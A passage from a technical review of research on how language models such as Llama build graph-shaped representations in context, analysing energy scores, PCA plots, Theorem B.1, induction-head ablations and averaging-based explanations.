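The energies in the main plots vary by a factor of about five. After standardization, the factor is about 1.4 for the grid and the lattice and only 1.15 for the ring, so most of that variation depends on the normalization. Park and colleagues describe the standardized curves as similar but noisier, which leaves out how much smaller the change is.

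The standardized plots are described in their caption as "zero mean centered", which suggests that the main plots divide by the activations' squared lengths measured from the origin. If so, the main curves could fall just because a vector shared by all the concepts grew.

Park and colleagues fit two straight segments to the accuracy curve to find where accuracy starts to climb steeply, which is after about 26 words for the sixteen-word grid. If the energy reaches its minimum shortly before that point, the 50-token averaging window is not yet full. The fall in energy could then come partly from averaging out noise, and standardization does not fully rule this out.

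In the PCA plots, the grid is only partly visible after 200 tokens and is clearest after 1,400, long after accuracy starts to rise. The early fall in energy and the later appearance of the grid may therefore be separate changes.

Lepori and colleagues repeated the measurement on three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B, using the all-pairs score, which has a known chance level. As the prompt grew, the score generally fell and the correlation between activation distances and grid distances rose. For some combinations of model and graph, the fit improved early and then got worse. Kowalyshyn and colleagues found no decline in their ring experiment. Energy thus often falls in this task, but not for every model, graph and normalization.

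### A baseline that only remembers

A model could follow the graph without representing its overall shape. Whenever the current word has appeared before, it could repeat whatever came next on that occasion, which is always a valid neighbor in a walk. Park and colleagues call this the memorization solution and calculate how quickly its accuracy would rise. If each word in the prompt were an independent random draw from n words, the chance that the current word had appeared among l earlier ones would be

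1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

With 25 words in the graph, this value is 0.64 after 25 words of prompt and 0.98 after 100. A stricter version allows copying only after a word has appeared twice, which lowers the value after 25 words to 0.26.

On a ring of 50 words and a 5×5 grid, Llama's accuracy rises slowly at first and then faster, with a visible break between the two phases, and fits neither curve. On hexagonal lattices of 48 to 286 words, its accuracy is generally below both curves, which Park and colleagues take as a sign that a different process may be involved.

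The comparison rules out a model that copies perfectly after one example. A model that copied weakly at first and more reliably with repetition could also have a slow phase and a fast phase. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which uses the same task on 3×3 and 4×4 grids, marks the point at which copying a previously seen successor becomes possible but does not treat it as an upper bound on graph learning.

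The formula is also inaccurate for walks, because a walk often returns to a word it has just left. On a 5×5 grid, the third word of a walk repeats the first almost a third of the time, whereas the formula gives 8%. The accuracy of a perfect copier would therefore start rising earlier than the baseline curve suggests. This does not show that Llama copies, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline cannot explain the geometry of the activations. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* attributes both the accuracy and the geometry to attention heads that copy from earlier words.

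### The energy-minimization hypothesis

Park and colleagues propose that the model finds the structure behind the prompt by minimizing an energy internally. The idea extends earlier theoretical work in which small transformers, given examples of a regression problem, appeared to run an optimization procedure within their layers without changing their weights.

Their formal hypothesis is much weaker, requiring only that the energy of a given layer's activations decays as the prompt gets longer. The energy curves test this directly. But energy can decay for many reasons, so a decaying curve does not show that the model computes the energy or adjusts its activations to reduce it.

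Early in the prompt, a model also could not minimize the energy of the true graph, because it has seen only some of the edges. Park and colleagues suggest that this explains why accuracy rises suddenly. While the known edges form separate pieces, the lowest-energy patterns only identify the pieces, and PCA would not show the graph. Once enough edges are known, they form a large connected piece, and its low eigenvectors describe its shape.

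Physicists study a similar transition in bond percolation, where adding edges at random between nodes eventually forms a large connected piece. Park and colleagues show that the start of the steep climb follows a power law in grid size, for grids of up to 361 nodes, which may support the analogy. They call the analogy loose because testing it properly would require graphs whose sizes differ by a factor of at least a hundred.

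Percolation fits the ring experiment better than the grid experiment. Each new edge in a grid walk starts at a word the walk has already reached, so the edges seen so far always form one connected piece. The ring prompts use random pairs, which can leave gaps. On the ring of ten, the fitted climb begins after about 13 examples. If each example is one pair, 13 examples cover 7.5 of the ten edges on average, which leaves the ring in two or three pieces.

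### What Theorem B.1 proves

Theorem B.1 connects energy minimization with the PCA plots. Its proof begins by splitting the matrix of activations into patterns:

H = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u_k is a list of n numbers, one per concept. The lists have length one and are at right angles to each other. Each v_k is a direction in activation space, and the singular value σ_k is the size of the pattern. The energy of H is the sum over k of σ_k² times the energy of u_k.

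The theorem concerns the matrix with the lowest energy among those whose singular values satisfy σ₁ ≥ ε₁, σ₂ ≥ ε₂ and so on, for a decreasing list of positive numbers ε. For example, the Laplacian of the path cold–cool–warm–hot has eigenvalues 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41. Suppose the lower bounds are 3, 2 and 1.

Making a pattern larger can never reduce the energy, so a minimizer can take each singular value at its lower bound and set any remaining ones to zero. The energy is then

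9E₁ + 4E₂ + E₃

where E_k is the energy of u_k. It remains to choose the patterns. Regrouping the terms gives

5E₁ + 3(E₁ + E₂) + (E₁ + E₂ + E₃)

Ky Fan showed in 1949 that any k perpendicular patterns of length one have a total energy of at least the sum of the k smallest eigenvalues. The energies of the three groups are therefore at least 0, 3 × 0.59 and 2.59. The low eigenvectors reach all three limits at once, for a total energy of 4.34. If the constant pattern had size 2 and u₂ had size 3, instead of the reverse, the total would rise to 7.27.

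The largest pattern in the minimizer is thus the constant one, a vector shared by all four concepts. PCA removes it by centering, which leaves the second eigenvector, with size 2, and the third, with size 1, as the two principal components. Three lower bounds therefore give two components, one fewer than the theorem's wording implies. The printed statement also confuses the letter for the number of bounds with the letter for the maximum number of patterns, but neither error affects the main argument.

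Without the lower bounds, the minimizer would be a matrix of zeros. With only the first bound, all the concepts would have the same activation, and with two, they would lie on a line. The chosen values of ε alone determine how many dimensions the picture has and how much the concepts spread along each one. If ε₂ and ε₃ were equal, the components could rotate freely within their plane. Park and colleagues do not derive these bounds from anything in the model or estimate them from its activations, so the theorem does not explain why Llama's activations spread out in two dimensions.

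The theorem also holds in only one direction. Activations that minimize the energy under these constraints have the low eigenvectors as their principal components, but activations with the same components may be far from any minimum. In the earlier example, where a perfect circle accounts for only 24% of the spread, the first two components can span exactly the right plane, yet the degree-weighted score is much closer to chance than to the minimum.

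### Comparing components with eigenvectors

To check the theorem empirically, Park and colleagues calculate the absolute cosine similarity between each of the first two principal components and the corresponding eigenvector. The two middle columns below show their results. The last column is derived from their cosines and gives the lowest subspace overlap compatible with them, along with the overlap expected by chance.

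| Graph | Component 1 and eigenvector 2 | Component 2 and eigenvector 3 | Minimum overlap (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid | 0.950 | 0.954 | 0.91 (0.13) |
| Ring of 10 | 0.942 | 0.930 | 0.88 (0.22) |
| Hexagonal lattice of 30 | 0.745 | 0.755 | 0.56 (0.07) |

The match is far better than chance on every graph. Park and colleagues use the last layer for the grid and the lattice, but they use the earlier layer 10 for the ring because the ring is visible there. Choosing a layer this way tends to raise the cosines. They similarly choose a different layer for each of the other models when plotting rings. In Llama-3.2-1B, the ring appears in the second and third components instead of the first two.

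Cosines between single vectors are not well defined for the ring or the square grid, because the second and third eigenvalues are equal (both 0.38 on the ring of ten and both 0.59 on the grid). As with the ring of four, the cosines depend on which pair of eigenvectors the software returns. Even if the activations fit the plane spanned by these eigenvectors perfectly, a randomly rotated pair gives two cosines of at least 0.95 only about one time in five.

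High cosines establish a good match, because no rotation can make two unrelated planes agree, but moderate ones are harder to interpret. The lattice's values of 0.745 and 0.755 could mean that its components lie partly outside the plane of the low eigenvectors, but a perfect match rotated by 41 degrees would give almost exactly the same values. The true overlap could be anywhere from 0.56 to nearly 1. Determining it would require the other two cosines, between component 1 and eigenvector 3 and between component 2 and eigenvector 2.

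### Weekdays with a new order

Words with strongly related meanings give a harder test. Engels and colleagues had found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle in calendar order. Park and colleagues placed the seven days on a new ring in shuffled order and gave the model random pairs of neighbors from it.

At layer 21, the first two principal components still show the calendar circle. The new ring's edges, drawn on that plot, cross the middle and form a star. The new ring itself appears in the third and fourth components. The prompt has added a second arrangement without removing the one from training, and the older one still accounts for more of the variance.

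The energy then depends strongly on the choice of components. For example, suppose the new ring joins each day to the day three later, giving the order Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Tuesday, Friday. Days that are three apart lie nearly opposite each other on the calendar circle, so its energy divided by spread over the new ring's edges is 3.80, the highest possible for any arrangement of seven points. A circle in the new order has a ratio of 0.75, the lowest possible. The two circles lie in planes at right angles to each other, so the activations can contain both.

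If the calendar circle has 70% of the variance and the new circle has 30%, the score for all four components is 2.89, which is worse than the chance level of 2.33. Scoring only components 1 and 2 would suggest the worst possible fit to the new ring, while scoring only components 3 and 4 would suggest a perfect fit. In this example, the overall score is better than chance only when the new circle has at least 48% of the variance.

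Park and colleagues plot the energy separately for all components, for components 1 and 2, and for components 3 and 4, and find that it is minimized in components 3 and 4. However, they identified this pair by its resemblance to the new ring, and with so few points some resemblance is guaranteed. Seven centered activations have only six principal components, or three consecutive pairs. The overlaps of these pairs with the new ring's lowest plane add up to 1, so at least one pair has an overlap of 1/3 or more, even for random activations. A fair label-shuffling test would choose the best pair again after each shuffle.

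Early in the prompt, the model's predictions follow the calendar. That tendency drops quickly and then fades slowly over several hundred examples, while predictions that follow the new ring become dominant. The calendar circle nevertheless has the most variance, so a researcher who looked only at the first two components would see it and miss the ring that the predictions follow.

### Moving a word to another node

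Park and colleagues also test whether the first two principal components affect the model's output. They take the activation of the last word in the prompt and replace its coordinates along these components with those of another word in the graph, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. If the model treats these coordinates as a position in the graph, it should next predict a neighbor of the other word instead of a neighbor of the last word in the prompt.

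They run the test on 1,000 random prompts and move the last word to every other node in turn, which gives 15,000 cases for the grid. The table reports Hit@1, the share of cases in which the model's top prediction is a neighbor of the target.

| Change to the activation | Ring | Grid | Hexagonal lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two components moved | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Three components moved | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
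| No change | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Random vector | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

Without the intervention, the score is above zero because the neighborhoods overlap, so the word the model would have predicted anyway is sometimes also a neighbor of the target. Moving two components more than triples the score on the grid. It also raises the total probability of the target's neighbors from 0.16 to 0.55, and the share of cases with at least one of them among the top three predictions from 33% to 95%.

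For the lattice, the paper reports a top-three rate of 0.32 and a total probability of 0.69, which cannot both be correct. Each node of a hexagonal lattice has at most three neighbors, so when none of them is among the top three predictions, their combined probability is at most one half. With a top-three rate of 0.32, the average total probability could be at most 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.66. The two numbers were probably swapped.

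Park and colleagues call the method rudimentary and conclude that the components have some causal effect but do not fully explain the predictions. Two coordinates are enough to specify a position on the grid, yet adding a third component raises the score from 0.57 to 0.68, so the model's predictions also depend on information outside the plotted plane.

It is also unclear whether the graph-like arrangement itself matters. The new coordinates come from the target word's average activation, and the first components are the directions in which the words differ most. Copying these coordinates makes the activation for apple more like the activation for sand, and the model may then predict the words that follow sand, whether or not the sixteen words form a grid. The random vector does not control for this, because it contains no information about the target. A closer control would copy the target's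 coordinates along two other components that do not show the graph. Lepori and colleagues instead gave models new tasks that depend on the graph, and the models mostly could not solve them.

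## How copying from the previous word yields the same picture

The memorization solution is to repeat whatever followed the current word earlier in the walk. Transformers can do this with a well-studied mechanism called an induction circuit. Arditi argues in a 2026 blog post, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, that these circuits explain Llama's accuracy on the 4×4 grid and, as a side effect, produce the grid in its activations.

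### Two heads that copy

Each transformer layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. At each token, a head gives weights to the current and earlier positions, averages their vectors using those weights, multiplies the average by a learned matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. A head attends to the positions it gives large weights. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in total.

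An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) illustrates it with the sequence a b c a b. A previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it, so at c it adds the information that the preceding token was b. In a later layer, an induction head at the final b attends to the position marked as preceded by b and copies the token there, c, to the output, regardless of what the tokens mean.

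In a walk, the same word can be followed by different words each time it appears. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a "statistical induction head" that handles this by combining all earlier transitions from the current state and predicting each successor in proportion to its frequency. On a long walk, the current word's neighbors follow it about equally often, so nearly all the predicted probability goes to valid next words.

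### Removing the heads

Arditi identified the heads by giving Llama-3.1-8B a sequence of 32 random tokens followed by the same sequence. He gave each head a previous-token score, which is its average attention to the preceding position, and an induction score, which is its average attention to the token that followed the current token's first occurrence. He then set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero and ran the grid task on 16 walks of 1,400 tokens.

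| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | not reported |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | still visible |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | not reported |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | broken up |

Without the top induction heads, accuracy still rises as the prompt gets longer. Without the top previous-token heads, it levels off.

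The grid is not enough for accurate predictions, since it remains after a change that cuts accuracy by more than half. However, none of these tests shows high accuracy without a grid. Removing the previous-token heads damages both accuracy and the grid. This would happen if each depended on copying the previous word, but also if accuracy depended on the grid. Arditi judged the grid by eye and did not calculate an energy or a subspace overlap, so partial damage could have gone unnoticed.

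Arditi's conference abstract states that induction circuits can fully explain the model's performance. But an accuracy of 0.40 is still twice what a model would score by guessing evenly among the sixteen words. Weaker induction heads among the remaining 992 may explain why accuracy stays above chance, though the experiment does not test this.

### One round of averaging on random vectors

A previous-token head adds a transformed copy of the preceding word's vector to the current one. In a random walk, the preceding word is always a neighbor, and all of a word's neighbors precede it about equally often. If the head copied vectors unchanged, averaging over many occurrences of a word would give its own vector plus the mean of its neighbors' vectors:

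ẽ_i = e_i + (1/d_i) Σ over neighbors j of e_j

where d_i is the number of neighbors of node i.

Arditi tested this on sixteen random vectors, each with 4,096 coordinates, the width of Llama's residual stream. PCA shows a shapeless cloud for the original vectors and a clear 4×4 grid after one round of neighbor averaging.

By the formula, the all-pairs score should fall from its chance level of 0.20 to about 0.11, roughly halfway to the lowest possible score of 0.037. The first two components contain 37% of the total spread. Plotting them gives a grid whose middle rows are 24% wider than its top and bottom rows, a distortion similar to the one in Llama's plots.

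Arditi also plotted individual activations from the last 200 tokens of a prompt. Activations for "math" tend to lie between the averages for "math" and "plane" when the previous word is "plane", and between the averages for "math" and "egg" when it is "egg". This supports the idea that each activation contains some information about the previous word.

### The same step on the ring of sixteen

On a ring, the effect of averaging is easier to follow because the Laplacian's eigenvectors are waves. A wave that completes k cycles around the ring has the value cos(2πkj/16) at node j, and there is a matching sine wave for each k from 1 to 7. The mean of a wave's two neighboring values is cos(2πk/16) times its value at the node itself. Adding the neighbor mean therefore multiplies the wave by

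1 + cos(2πk/16)

Random vectors have, on average, the same variance in every wave. The table gives the share of variance in each group of waves after one round, with and without each node's own vector in the sum.

| Cycles k | Factor with own vector | Share of variance | Factor without own vector | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.92 | 37% | 0.92 | 24% |
| 2 | 1.71 | 29% | 0.71 | 14% |
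| 3 | 1.38 | 19% | 0.38 | 4% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.62 | 4% | −0.38 | 4% |
| 6 | 0.29 | 1% | −0.71 | 14% |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.1% | −0.92 | 24% |
| 8 | 0 | 0% | −1.00 | 14% |

When the node's own vector is included, the degree-weighted score falls from its chance level of 1.07 to 0.40, two thirds of the way to the minimum of 0.076. The two waves with k = 1 are the low eigenvectors that, used as coordinates, place the ring's nodes on a circle. They contain only 37% of the variance, but no other pair contains more, so PCA puts them first.

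This ordering is reliable only when the vectors have many coordinates. The expected variance in each k = 1 wave is 27% higher than in each k = 2 wave. With ten coordinates, these variances would fluctuate randomly by about 45%, enough to hide the difference. With 4,096 coordinates, they fluctuate by about 2%, and the first two components have an expected overlap of about 0.99 with the lowest eigenvectors.

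If the node's own vector is left out, each new vector is the mean of its two neighbors' original vectors. Although this averaging uses only neighbors in the graph, the degree-weighted score is 8/7 ≈ 1.14, slightly worse than chance. Adjacent nodes have no original vectors in common, because node 5 receives the vectors of nodes 4 and 6, while node 6 receives those of nodes 5 and 7. Nodes two steps apart share one original vector, so they are closer together than adjacent nodes are. The largest component is the k = 8 wave, which changes sign at every step, so the first two components do not show a ring.

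This happens because a ring of sixteen nodes, like the 4×4 grid, is bipartite, meaning that its nodes can be split into two groups so that every edge joins one group to the other. If we repeat the averaging without each node's own vector, the alternating wave keeps its size while every other nonconstant wave shrinks, and the score approaches 2, the highest possible on the ring. The graph may therefore have determined the vectors even when the energy score is poor.

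Much weaker averaging, adding only 26% of the neighbor mean to random vectors, can match the score of 0.828 that Kowalyshyn and colleagues measured for their ring in Llama. In 4,096 dimensions, the first two principal components would still have an expected overlap of about 0.93 with the lowest eigenvectors, so a PCA plot would show a ring.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues nevertheless treat a coherent graph in the activations as evidence against a pure induction account. They also interleave walks on a ring and a grid that use the same sixteen words, and find both shapes in orthogonal subspaces. They argue that copying would produce a single blended representation. But neighbor averaging over an equal mixture of the two walks would give the lowest plane of each graph about twice the average variance. If the two graphs arrange the words in unrelated ways, these planes are nearly orthogonal, so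 copying alone could make both shapes recoverable.

### Many processes have the same leading components

The ring calculation is an example of a more general result. Let S = HHᵀ be the similarity matrix, whose entries are the dot products of pairs of activations. After centering, its eigenvectors are the principal components. Suppose S = f(L), so that S has the same eigenvectors as the Laplacian L, with each eigenvalue λ replaced by f(λ). If f is decreasing, the smallest nonzero eigenvalues of L correspond to the largest eigenvalues of S that remain after centering. The principal components are then the low eigenvectors of L, in order, whatever the exact form of f.

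On the ring, averaging with the node's own vector gives f(λ) = (2 − λ/2)², which decreases over the whole range of eigenvalues from 0 to 4. Averaging without it gives (1 − λ/2)², which falls to zero at λ = 2 and then rises again. Heat spreading along the edges for time t gives e^(−2tλ), which also decreases. Even without spreading or averaging, if the similarity of two nodes halves with each step between them, the first two components are again the k = 1 waves, with 35% of the variance.

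All these decreasing functions give the same plot of unit-length components. They differ in how they divide the variance among the components, and this division determines the normalized energy. But the energy is a single average, and many divisions have the same average. Low energy therefore cannot identify the process, even when combined with a perfect subspace overlap.

Copying and energy minimization can be the same operation. The gradient of tr(HᵀLH) is 2LH, so a gradient step of size η multiplies each eigenvector's contribution by 1 − 2ηλ. *Stabilizing Transformer Training Through Consensus* (2026) calls a step with this factor a low-pass filter, since it reduces sharply varying patterns more than slowly varying ones. On the ring, adding the mean of its neighbors to each vector gives the factor 2 − λ/2, or 2(1 − λ/4). This is one gradient step with η = 1/8 followed by doubling all the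 vectors. A previous-token head that copied vectors unchanged would therefore take an energy-minimizing step on the class means, although nothing in the model calculates an energy.

### What the learned matrix changes

A real attention head multiplies the vectors it copies by a learned matrix. Arditi lists this as a limitation of his toy model and notes that a single head cannot copy a vector unchanged, because its low-rank matrix loses most directions. The sign and direction of the copied vector can determine whether averaging brings neighbors together.

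Di Giovanni, Rowbottom and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding convolution on graphs via energies*, analyze this for graph neural networks in which each node keeps its own vector and adds its neighbors' vectors after multiplying them by a symmetric weight matrix. This update follows the steepest descent of an energy that need not be the Dirichlet energy. It pulls neighbors' vectors together along the matrix's eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues and pushes them apart along those with negative eigenvalues. On the ring, an eigenvalue of μ gives the factor 1 + μcos(2πk/16). Setting μ = −1 subtracts the neighbor mean instead of adding it, which raises the degree-weighted score of random vectors to 1.67.

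A previous-token head could also place the copied information in directions unrelated to the words' own vectors. If the copies kept their original size, the score on the ring would be 24/22 ≈ 1.09, again slightly worse than chance, and the alternating wave would be the largest component. An induction head would still have all the information it needs about the previous word, but PCA would not show a ring. Arditi's plot of individual activations suggests that Llama's copies are not in unrelated directions, because each activation is shifted toward the average for the preceding word.

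Measurements on trained transformers also show that attention does not always make vectors more alike. *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner, 2024) found that similarity between vectors increased with depth in several image models trained on ImageNet, decreased in a smaller image model, and fluctuated in a language model. In the paper's simplified theory with fixed attention, the outcome depends on the eigenvalues of the matrices that transform the copied vectors. An attention pattern alone therefore does not show that a head lowers the energy.

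### Repeated averaging over the prompt and the layers

Arditi's toy model also does not explain why the grid becomes clear only late in the prompt, even though previous-token heads are active from the start. Park and colleagues always average over the last 50 tokens, so the sharper grid at 1,400 tokens does not come from averaging over more tokens. Arditi suggests that Yang and colleagues' theory may give a fuller account.

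The theory describes convergence in two directions. Within a layer, as the prompt grows, all the activations of one word approach a single vector that depends only on the word. From layer to layer, attention then averages these limiting vectors, and repeated averaging makes the slowest patterns dominate. Yang and colleagues assume a particular form of attention instead of deriving it from the model's weights. It combines four types:

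| Type of attention | Where it goes | Effect on the limiting vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Self | Occurrences of the current word | Keeps the word's own vector |
| Neighbor | Occurrences of its graph neighbors | Adds an average of the neighbors' vectors |
| Other | Occurrences of all words | Adds the same vector to every word |
| Sink | The first token of the prompt | Adds the same vector to every word |

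The last two types don't affect the principal components, because centering removes any vector shared by all the words. If self attention has weight a and neighbor attention has weight b, a layer multiplies the wave of frequency k on the ring by a + b cos(2πk/16). Arditi's toy model corresponds to one layer with a = b, apart from overall scale.

The main theorem applies in the limit where the prompt length goes to infinity first, and then the number of layers. In this limit, the leading nonconstant eigenvectors of the averaging process outweigh all the rest, as long as the other parts of each layer do not amplify the sharper patterns enough to cancel the effect. Repeated rounds of averaging with equal weights on the ring, starting from random vectors, give the following results.

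| Rounds of averaging | Degree-weighted score | Variance in the two slowest waves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.07 | 13% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 37% |
| 2 | 0.26 | 51% |
| 4 | 0.16 | 68% |
| 8 | 0.11 | 87% |

The plot of the first two components is almost the same from the first round onward, but the share of the variance that these components explain changes with further rounds.

The table also shows how total energy can fall while its low-frequency terms grow, as Yang and colleagues observed when they held the activations' overall size fixed. In the first round, the score drops from 1.07 to 0.40. The contribution of the two slowest waves rises from 0.010 to 0.028, because their share of the variance nearly triples while their eigenvalue stays the same. The score still falls because the contribution of the sharper waves drops by much more.

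If the overall size were not fixed, averaging alone would shrink every nonconstant wave, since a + b is at most 1. Any absolute growth must come from another part of the layer, possibly the residual connection, which adds each layer's input to its output and changes the factor to 1 + a + b cos(2πk/16). Yang and colleagues leave it out of their main model and note in an appendix that it slows convergence. With a = b = ½, for example, 32 layers would enlarge the k = 1 waves relative to the k = 2 waves by a factor of 46 without the residual connection, but only by a factor of 6 with it.

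### How well the theory fits Llama

Yang and colleagues state that the four types explain over 70% of attention in real models. Their appendix shows that the figure, more than 72%, covers only self, neighbor and sink attention. The "other" type includes every position, so counting it would bring the total to 100%. The figure also combines neighbor attention with attention to the first token, which performs no neighbor averaging. On the 4×4 grid, a head that spread its attention evenly over a long walk would put about 28% on the current word and its neighbors by chance.

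The theory also requires attention to be divided among the allowed words in proportion to how often they have appeared, which the 72% figure does not test. A previous-token head does not meet this condition, because it puts all its attention on one neighbor at a time. Its output becomes an average only when a researcher combines many occurrences of the current word, whereas in the theory the averaging happens within each activation.

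The two accounts therefore lead to different predictions. Yang and colleagues predict that all activations of a word converge as the prompt gets longer, whichever word came before. In Arditi's plot, the activations of a word still form separate clusters for different preceding words after about 1,400 tokens, so convergence is incomplete at that layer and prompt length. Measuring whether the clusters get closer to each other as the prompt grows would show whether the theory is right about the trend.

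The distortion of the grid might also seem to support the theory. Attention that weights words by frequency averages over a reweighted graph, where each edge's weight is proportional to the product of its two nodes' visit frequencies. A random walk visits nodes in proportion to their number of neighbors, so an edge between two inner nodes of the 4×4 grid has a relative weight of 4 × 4 = 16, while an edge at a corner has 2 × 3 = 6. All edges of a ring have equal weight. Yang and colleagues find that the eigenvectors of the reweighted graph's normalized adjacency matrix look more like Llama's compressed grid than the original graph's eigenvectors do.

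But according to their theorem, the words' limiting positions are these eigenvectors divided by the square root of each node's total edge weight. This division removes most of the distortion. The middle rows are 59% wider than the outer rows before the division and only 6% wider after it. In Arditi's toy model, which weights all neighbors equally, they are 24% wider. Compression near the edge of the grid is therefore evidence for frequency weighting only if the amount of compression also matches what frequency weighting predicts.

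The reweighting also affects which energy to use, since Bison and Sperduti warn against using a Laplacian that does not match the process. If Yang and colleagues are right, the original grid's energy is slightly mismatched to the process, and the reweighted graph's energy is the appropriate one.

To test a prediction about noise, Yang and colleagues also replace 1% of the steps in a walk with jumps to a random word. They find that, with a long enough prompt, the model's predictions contain no invalid transitions, and they attribute this to the suppression of high-frequency patterns. An induction circuit that counts transitions and chooses the most frequent successor would also avoid invalid transitions, without any bias toward smooth patterns. On the 4×4 grid, each true neighbor follows a word about 25% to 50% of the time, while any particular wrong word follows it about 0.06% of the time.

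### When averaging counts as a spectral mechanism

The result of a spectral mechanism should depend little on the initial activations, but the result of Arditi's single round of averaging depends on them heavily. It produces a ring from random vectors because these have equal variance in all waves. Suppose instead that the words' original meanings gave a k = 4 wave five times the variance of each k = 1 wave. One round multiplies the variance of the k = 1 waves by 3.7 and leaves that of the k = 4 wave unchanged, so the k = 4 wave would remain the largest component.

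Eight rounds would multiply the variance of the k = 1 waves by about 35,000 relative to the k = 4 wave, and the ring would dominate from almost any starting point. Repeated averaging like this can fairly be called energy minimization, even if the model doesn't represent an energy. A few weak rounds are better described as a filter that favors low eigenvectors, and the output may not resemble those eigenvectors.

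The existing evidence does not clearly place Llama in either group. The layer-by-layer growth of low-frequency terms fits repeated averaging, but one strong round followed by smaller changes could look similar. In Park and colleagues' weekday experiment, the calendar circle kept more variance than the new ring, so the process does not always overcome the starting arrangement. A direct test would add a known wave to the activations at an early layer and measure how each later layer changes the wave's size. If the layers act as a spectral mechanism, they should repeatedly shrink sharp waves relative to slow ones.

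### Removing the plane that contains the grid

The model could still use the grid even if copying produced it. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, tested this by removing the grid's directions while leaving the heads intact. He took the first two principal components from ten runs with the same words in the same places, combined them with another PCA, and kept three directions that contained 93.3% of their variation. Removing these directions lowered average accuracy on ten new prompts from 89.4% to 69.5%, while accuracy was 89.7% after removing three random directions.

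Removing the three directions and the top two copying heads together also reduced accuracy more than removing either alone. With the top 32 copying heads removed, accuracy was 28%, and removing the three directions as well lowered it to 20%. Ransome describes this as barely above a chance level of 18.8%, the average share of the sixteen words that are valid next steps. But a random walk spends more time on inner nodes, which have more neighbors, so guessing would score 19.8% on the walk. The combined removal therefore leaves the model with essentially no ability to do the task.

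Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how the copying heads contribute to performance. In his summary of the earlier post, however, he attributes the neighbor mixing to induction heads and says that removing them destroys both performance and geometry. In Arditi's experiment, the grid remained when the induction heads were removed and broke up when the previous-token heads were removed. The scores Ransome quotes and reproduces for "copy heads", about 55% with two removed and 28% with 32 removed, match Arditi's results for previous-token heads.

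If removing 32 previous-token heads already breaks up the grid, the further drop from 28% to 20% in the combined test is hard to attribute to losing the grid. In that case, either the three directions also contain other information that the model uses, or the damaged activations retain some structure that the plots don't show.

The removed directions likely also carry the identity of the words, which induction heads need to find a match. A random control does not test for this, either here or in Park and colleagues' intervention. A closer control would remove three other directions that separate the words equally well but do not show the grid.

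Ransome's comparison of subspaces rules out a fixed plane that Llama uses for positions on any grid. Different walks produced very similar planes when the words stayed in the same places, but the planes were barely aligned when he shuffled the words' places. Neighbor averaging predicts this change, because each direction of the plane is a weighted sum of the words' vectors and the weights depend on where the words are. Gradient descent on the Dirichlet energy, starting from the same word vectors, would predict it too.

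## Does a good score show that the model uses the graph?

Ransome tested whether Llama uses the grid by removing part of its activations. Lepori and colleagues left the activations alone and gave four models a task whose answer depends on the graph but cannot be copied from the walk. They concluded that the graph-like geometry is largely inert. Kowalyshyn and colleagues intervened on Llama's activations and concluded that information about the graph helps control the model's predictions. These experiments test different kinds of use, so the two conclusions may not conflict.

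### One layout, two prompts

Lepori and colleagues presented each walk in two ways. In the prefilled condition, the walk is the start of the model's reply, and the model continues it. In the instructed condition, the walk is in the user's message, and the model must give the next word in its reply. A few formatting markers that end the user's turn and start the model's therefore separate the last word of the walk from the answer.

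The models were instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo-2-13B. Each saw 1,000 random assignments of words to each of the four graphs. For each combination of model, graph and condition, the prompt length was the one between 100 and 1,600 tokens that gave the best match between activation distances and graph distances.

The models reliably predicted a valid next word in the prefilled condition but struggled in the instructed one, and lengthening the instructed walks to 1,500 tokens did not help. Yet the two conditions had nearly the same normalized energy and distance correlation. Where they differed, the representations in the instructed condition fit the graph slightly better.

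This shows that a good score does not guarantee good predictions, but the scores could hardly have differed much. They are computed from words in the walk, and in these models a word's activation depends only on the text up to that word. The markers that make the instructed task harder come after the walk, so they cannot affect the scores.

Copying could also explain the drop in accuracy, although Lepori and colleagues did not test this. In the prefilled condition, the current token is the last word of the walk, so an induction head finds a valid neighbor. In the instructed condition, the current token is a formatting marker, so the model must retrieve the last word and then look up its successors. Repeating the last word at the start of the model's reply would test this. If accuracy recovered, the drop would come from difficulty retrieving the word rather than difficulty using the layout.

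### How strong the layouts were

The distance correlation is the RSA score that compares straight-line distances between activations with Manhattan distances on the graph. Its average under a label shuffle is exactly 0 for every graph, which makes it easier to interpret than the all-pairs energy score. Its maximum can be below 1. A perfect flat 4×4 grid scores 0.96, because the straight-line distance between diagonally separated nodes is shorter than the Manhattan distance.

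The correlation can also be high when the layout accounts for little of the variance. Suppose sixteen activations have 10% of their variance along an evenly spaced line and 90% in other directions that put every pair equally far apart. The distances increase steadily along the line, so the correlation is above 0.96. But the all-pairs score is 0.113, only a tenth of the way from its chance level of 0.125 to the minimum of 0.002.

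The paper's appendix plots both scores for three contrasting cases. The values below are approximate because they come from the plots' axes.

| Model and graph | Lowest energy score | Chance level | Progress from chance to minimum | Highest distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, 5×5 grid | 0.080 | 0.133 | 45% | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 27B, line of 25 | 0.058 | 0.080 | 28% | 0.45 |
| OLMo-2-13B, line of 16 | 0.110 | 0.125 | 12% | 0.40 |

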